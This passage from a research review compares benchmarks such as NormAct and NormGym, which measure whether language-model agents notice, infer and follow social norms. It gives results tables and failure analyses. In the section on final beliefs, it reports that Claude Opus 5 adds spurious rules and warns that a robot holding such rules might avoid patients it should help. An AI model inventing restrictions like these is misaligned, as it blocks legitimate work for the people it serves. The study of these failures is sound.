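Of these tests, *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to the robot's situation. It has 550 simulated first-person scenes, each with an ordinary goal that the agent can reach with or without breaking a norm. For example, the agent might cross the road at the crosswalk or take the direct route. The instructions state only the goal. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned a sequence of actions for every scene. They reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. When the instructions also stated the rule, compliance rose to 63.8%.

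To find out what was missing, Zhao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro different kinds of help:

| Help | Norm followed | Goal reached | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 77.6% | 19.5% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a large database | 24.5% | 83.6% | 23.1% |
| A broad category, such as traffic rules | 43.5% | 78.9% | 43.5% |
| A hint that a small trained model wrote from the image | 50.2% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
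| A description of the relevant objects and their positions | 67.1% | 67.5% | 50.2% |
| The rule itself | 70.4% | 74.9% | 59.6% |

Describing the relevant facts helped nearly as much as stating the rule, even though the description mentioned no norm. Stating general norms hardly helped. So the model had apparently learned the norms but didn't connect them with the situation it was given.

However, people wrote those descriptions and chose which facts to include, so the descriptions already highlight certain features of the scene, as published stories do. They may have helped because the model had failed to see an object, or because mentioning the object signalled that it mattered. A description of everything in the scene, including the relevant facts, would help to distinguish these explanations.

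EgoNormia seems to show the opposite, since Rezaei and colleagues attributed over 70% of errors to faulty reasoning about norms and under 25% to perception. But a model can recognise every object in a scene and still not notice which one matters, which would fit both results. Retrieval also worked better in EgoNormia, raising GPT-4o's score from 39.8% to 49.2%. The program retrieved worked examples from similar situations, which may show what to look for in a way that a general norm doesn't.

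A model may notice a norm in NormAct and still break it. Without help, none of the three models washed a used dish or returned a shared object when the norm required it. They may have assumed that they should do only what they were instructed to do. Even when told the rule, they washed the dishes in only 42.7% of trials.

The visual tests also use norms that their designers already knew. Someone had to decide that the crosswalk mattered before a program could check whether the agent used it. Such a benchmark can show that a model misses familiar features, but it can't credit a model for noticing a relevant fact that the designers missed. The human assessors of 2025 could at least have recognised such a fact in an answer. *NormGym* uses unfamiliar norms, but it supplies the features.

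## Inferring an unfamiliar norm when the features are supplied

A robot that has all the features it needs can still infer the wrong norm. *NormGym* tests this case by giving a model nearly all the relevant information from the start and having it work out which rule the community enforces.

### Competence and compliance

The benchmark measures normative competence. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines this as the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the behaviour that caused them, and adjust one's own behaviour. The essay distinguishes it from normative compliance, which means following norms even when a violation would probably go unpunished. For example, a pickpocket who always knows when people are watching has normative competence without normative compliance.

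They also give a formal definition, in which an agent that may enter any of a range of communities is ε-competent if its average result is within ε of that of an agent that already knows each community's norms and sanctions. If the only way to learn a rule is to break it and suffer the penalty, ε cannot fall below a certain level. In NormGym, an agent earns 20 points for completing a task and loses 20 for each violation, so a newcomer that has to break a rule once to learn it loses as much as it would earn from a task. A newcomer that learns from other agents' violations avoids this loss.

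### A café with a hidden rule

The newcomer is one of six to ten agents in a small grid world with a layout such as a café, a bank or a library. Each agent has errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. A language model controls the newcomer, and simple route-planning programs control the others. During the learning phase, all but one of these programs obey a hidden norm. Whenever any agent breaks the norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step.

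Learning lasts 200 steps and always takes place in the café. The model's last stated belief about the norm then stays fixed for six tests, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar layout. In every test the shortest route breaks the norm, so a newcomer that ignores the norm always fails. A test counts as a joint success only if the newcomer completes both errands without breaking the norm.

The designers made the 50 norms arbitrary so that models could not simply recall them from training. The norms belong to four families:

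| Family | Norms | Example | What usually decides whether a move is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave by the bottom door | The cell the agent enters |
| Procedure | 11 | Move only on even-numbered turns | The clock or the agent's own earlier moves |
| Coordination | 16 | The queue starts one step to the left, then runs straight back from the counter | Where the other agents are standing |
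| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts sit top left, green bottom left, blue bottom right | The agent's group, or who is already there |

Seven of the norms separate agents by shirt colour. This is harmless in a simulated café, but a real community could enforce the same rule between ethnic groups, and an agent that learned it quickly would count as equally competent.

The prompt supplies most of the features. It states the step number, the newcomer's current goal, and the positions of all agents and objects. It also repeats the last ten steps, which cover most of the history that the procedure norms require. The paper also describes a symbolic list of the other agents' groups, actions and sanctions. In the prompts it prints, however, the groups and other agents' sanctions appear only in an accompanying picture, where the model has to find the shirt colours and red crosses. The prompt explains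 what a red cross means, so the model doesn't have to recognise disapproval in a face or a tone of voice.

### What the models achieved

The three strongest models completed 86% to 96% of their errands in the café. They managed this without a violation much less often. The table shows joint success in the café, in per cent:

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
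| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

In unfamiliar layouts, the first three scored 51.3%, 40.7% and 16.7%, so most of what they had learned carried over. None of the four smaller open models scored above 4% in either setting.

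GPT-5.6 Sol failed 56% of the tests when it had to infer the norm and 9.3% when the researchers gave it the norm. Supplying the norm therefore removed about five-sixths of its failures, and the rest were mistakes in applying the norm.

Both leading models did best on access norms, which require neither history nor attention to other agents. Among the other norms, whether a norm requires either of these doesn't predict the scores well. Queues require the newcomer to keep track of everyone else, yet Claude Opus 5 did nearly as well on them as on access norms, while GPT-5.6 Sol had its lowest score on them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on queues rose from 20.8% to 91.7% once it knew the norms, so it was able to follow them.

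The human figures show that the tests are solvable, which was their purpose, but they don't show that an average person does better than Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, or about four people per norm, and the table gives only the best result for each norm. If everyone had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of four people would master it 88% of the time. There is other evidence that people are good at inferring norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) describes a human tendency to identify, adopt and enforce local norms from an early age.

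Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly even with a million training steps per norm, with two types of network reaching 8.0% and 12.7% joint success. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks completed nearly all their errands in the café. With penalties, they waited in about 55% of steps and never moved in about a fifth of the tests. They apparently learned that moving could be penalised, but not which moves the norm forbids.

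### Whose violations the models learn from

At each step of the learning phase, the model outputs its current belief about the norm, and GPT-5.6 Sol scores how close this is to the truth. Human raters agreed with its scores in 70% of 300 cases. The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of full accuracy, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

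The model's beliefs improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

This pattern is partly reasonable, because a single act of compliance is usually weak evidence, as the Bayesian calculation for the side door showed. But many such acts can be decisive, and at least one model failed to use them. Between steps 40 and 96, GPT-5.6 Sol maintained that agents must not move within a distance of six from an agent of another group. Other agents made 173 such moves in that period, and none was sanctioned. The model revised its belief only at step 96, after it was penalised for one of its own moves.

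In NormGym every violation brings a sanction, so any one of those 173 unpunished moves refutes the belief. Even a learner that expected half of all violations to go unpunished should have dropped it quickly, because each unpunished move would halve the odds that the belief was true. Ten moves would divide the odds by 1,024, and 173 would divide them by about 10⁵².

Watching others is especially important for correcting beliefs that are too strict. A newcomer that wrongly thinks a move is forbidden will avoid it, and so may never discover the mistake from its own experience. With the opposite mistake, it will make the move and get a penalty.

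Language models have a related weakness when they choose their own tests. In *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), models had to discover a hidden rule about three numbers by proposing examples and learning whether each one fitted the rule. They tended to propose examples that fitted their current guess, which can't reveal that the guess is too narrow. Among the six models that reasoned before answering, prompts to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. These are older models, and the best of them gained only five percentage points. A similar instruction might help in NormGym, although there the model already had the counterexamples in view and only had to check its belief against them.

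The difference between a model's own violations and those of others is harder to interpret, because the prompts present them differently. The text reports the newcomer's own violation, the memory marks it, and a separate list keeps up to five older ones. Another agent's violation appears only as a red cross in one picture, and it stays in the memory only if the model mentioned it in its reasoning. Models also break the norm mostly when their beliefs are wrong, which is when they have most to correct. The comparison would be fairer if the prompts reported everyone's violations in the same form.

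Many final beliefs also contained rules that the community didn't have. Claude Opus 5 often listed four or more rules, of which 43% were spurious and another 29% repeated the task instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue with a bend to the left, but added a required exit route and several areas to keep out of. The model still had the highest joint success, presumably because most of these extra rules didn't block its errands. A robot with such beliefs on a hospital ward might stay away from patients it should help.

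### Norms and mere habits

A model could do well in NormGym just by copying what most agents do. To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol did this, Li and colleagues took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit, such as pausing for one step after each step they moved. The model still scored 100% on six of the eight norms and never mistook the habit for the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbade a door. In one case, it took the pauses as a sign that agents were queueing and giving way to each other.

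This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it covers one model and only norms that the model had already mastered. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with a less favourable result. A newcomer joins a group of language models that debate exam questions. The group enforces one of 48 made-up norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble". If the newcomer's message breaks the norm, the others reply only "No response." and don't share their reasoning. A newcomer given only a record of earlier debates largely failed to learn the norms, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. It did much better with a separate program that inferred the norm and edited its messages.

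The researchers then gave individual group members harmless habits of their own. The programs copied these too, and those that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm was to include a certain symbol, but the inferred rule also required a triangle, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The programs kept copying even when it interfered with the task. When answers were limited to 200 words and the habits included things like opening with a sonnet, the best model's accuracy and norm-following both fell by more than half. Wynn and colleagues point out that children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback.

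The habits in this experiment should have been easier to recognise than the one in NormGym, which the whole community shared. Here only some members had the habits, and nobody punished the others for lacking them. But silence is a much less informative sanction than a red cross, and many of the models were smaller. So the two results don't contradict each other, but GPT-5.6 Sol's success with six norms is not enough to show that language models can generally separate norms from habits.

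### Training on other norms

Perhaps models just need practice. Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained separate versions for each family and compared four exercises:

| Exercise | Joint success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted action | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
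| Choose actions and judge moves | 13.7% |

The best result was 7 successes in 51 tests, with three tests for each of 17 norms. The model did much better on the exercises it had practised. After practising judgements, it correctly classified 80% of other agents' moves under new norms, up from 53%, but its joint success stayed at zero. Its beliefs still hardly changed after it observed other agents. The model is much smaller than the leading ones, so larger models might benefit more from the same training.

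### Terms, hypotheses and evidence

To infer a norm, a model must have the terms to express it, think of the right rule, and use the evidence to choose that rule over others. A lack of terms can't explain most of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, because it could usually follow a norm when the researchers stated it. But a model may understand a term when somebody uses it and still not think of it unprompted. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed on queues because it never considered the right shape, or because it considered it but misread the evidence.

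Giving a leading model the list of 50 norms and asking which one is in force would help to separate these explanations. If it succeeded, its main problem without the list would be thinking of hypotheses. The nearest result is from the small Qwen model, which picked the right norm from a list 17% of the time before training and 47% afterwards. So a small model had difficulty using the evidence even when it was given the candidates.

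Sanctions in NormGym are certain, so each sanction rules out every candidate norm that would have allowed the move, and each unpunished move rules out every candidate that would have forbidden it. If an observation eliminates half the candidates on average, six observations are enough to reduce 50 norms to one, far fewer than the hundreds of moves a newcomer sees in 200 steps.

A program can do this kind of elimination far more reliably than a language model, but it needs a list of candidates. Oldenburg and Tan, whose Bayesian learner chose among 68 ready-made norms, suggest that language models could supply the initial probabilities of different norms. Those probabilities would reflect what the language model has learned about what communities tend to care about, and the program would update them with the evidence. Such a learner would have dropped the belief about other groups after the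 first few unpunished moves, but it would still fail if the language model never proposed the right norm.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) studies a different kind of learning, but it also suggests that language models use information from their peers poorly. In its experiment, groups of ten agents chose repeatedly among 25 options with unknown payoffs and could look at what a peer had just chosen and earned. A simple algorithm earned more when it could observe peers, so the information was useful. Three small language models showed no clear gain at equal cost and earned 30% to 52% less per token. Their mistake was nearly the opposite of the one in NormGym, however, because they copied good options so readily that they stopped looking for better ones.

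### A tidier community than most

Learning a norm is easier in NormGym than it would be on a ward, because the norm never changes and a sanction immediately follows every violation, which leaves little doubt about which move caused it. If sanctions came up to ten steps late, any of the last ten moves might be responsible. But a newcomer in NormGym can't ask anyone about the norm, whereas a new nurse who wasn't sure about the side door would probably ask a colleague. Hadfield and colleagues count seeking out information about norms among the abilities a competent agent needs.

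The other agents in NormGym follow scripts. They obey the norm because their route planner excludes forbidden moves, and the simulator rather than the agents issues sanctions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes testing whether a community maintains a norm by removing its members' means of rewarding and punishing one another and seeing whether the behaviour disappears. In NormGym the behaviour would remain. This hardly matters for testing whether a newcomer can learn a rule, but it means that the benchmark can't show how a newcomer's mistakes might weaken or change a norm.

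Anagnou and Salge also argue that if researchers tell a model what is at stake, they can't find out what it would have considered to be at stake on its own. NormGym's prompt tells the model what is at stake by stating the penalty for a violation, but a robot on a ward would have no such figure.

Newer models have overtaken those in the table but have no published NormGym scores yet. Some of them learn from their peers in other settings. In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model work out hidden mathematical functions, with or without a shared message board. With the board, Gemini 4 Argon's average score rose from 0.63 to 0.94 out of 1, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gained about 0.1. But these models read messages that their peers had chosen to post, which is closer to being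 told a norm than to inferring one from how others move around a café.
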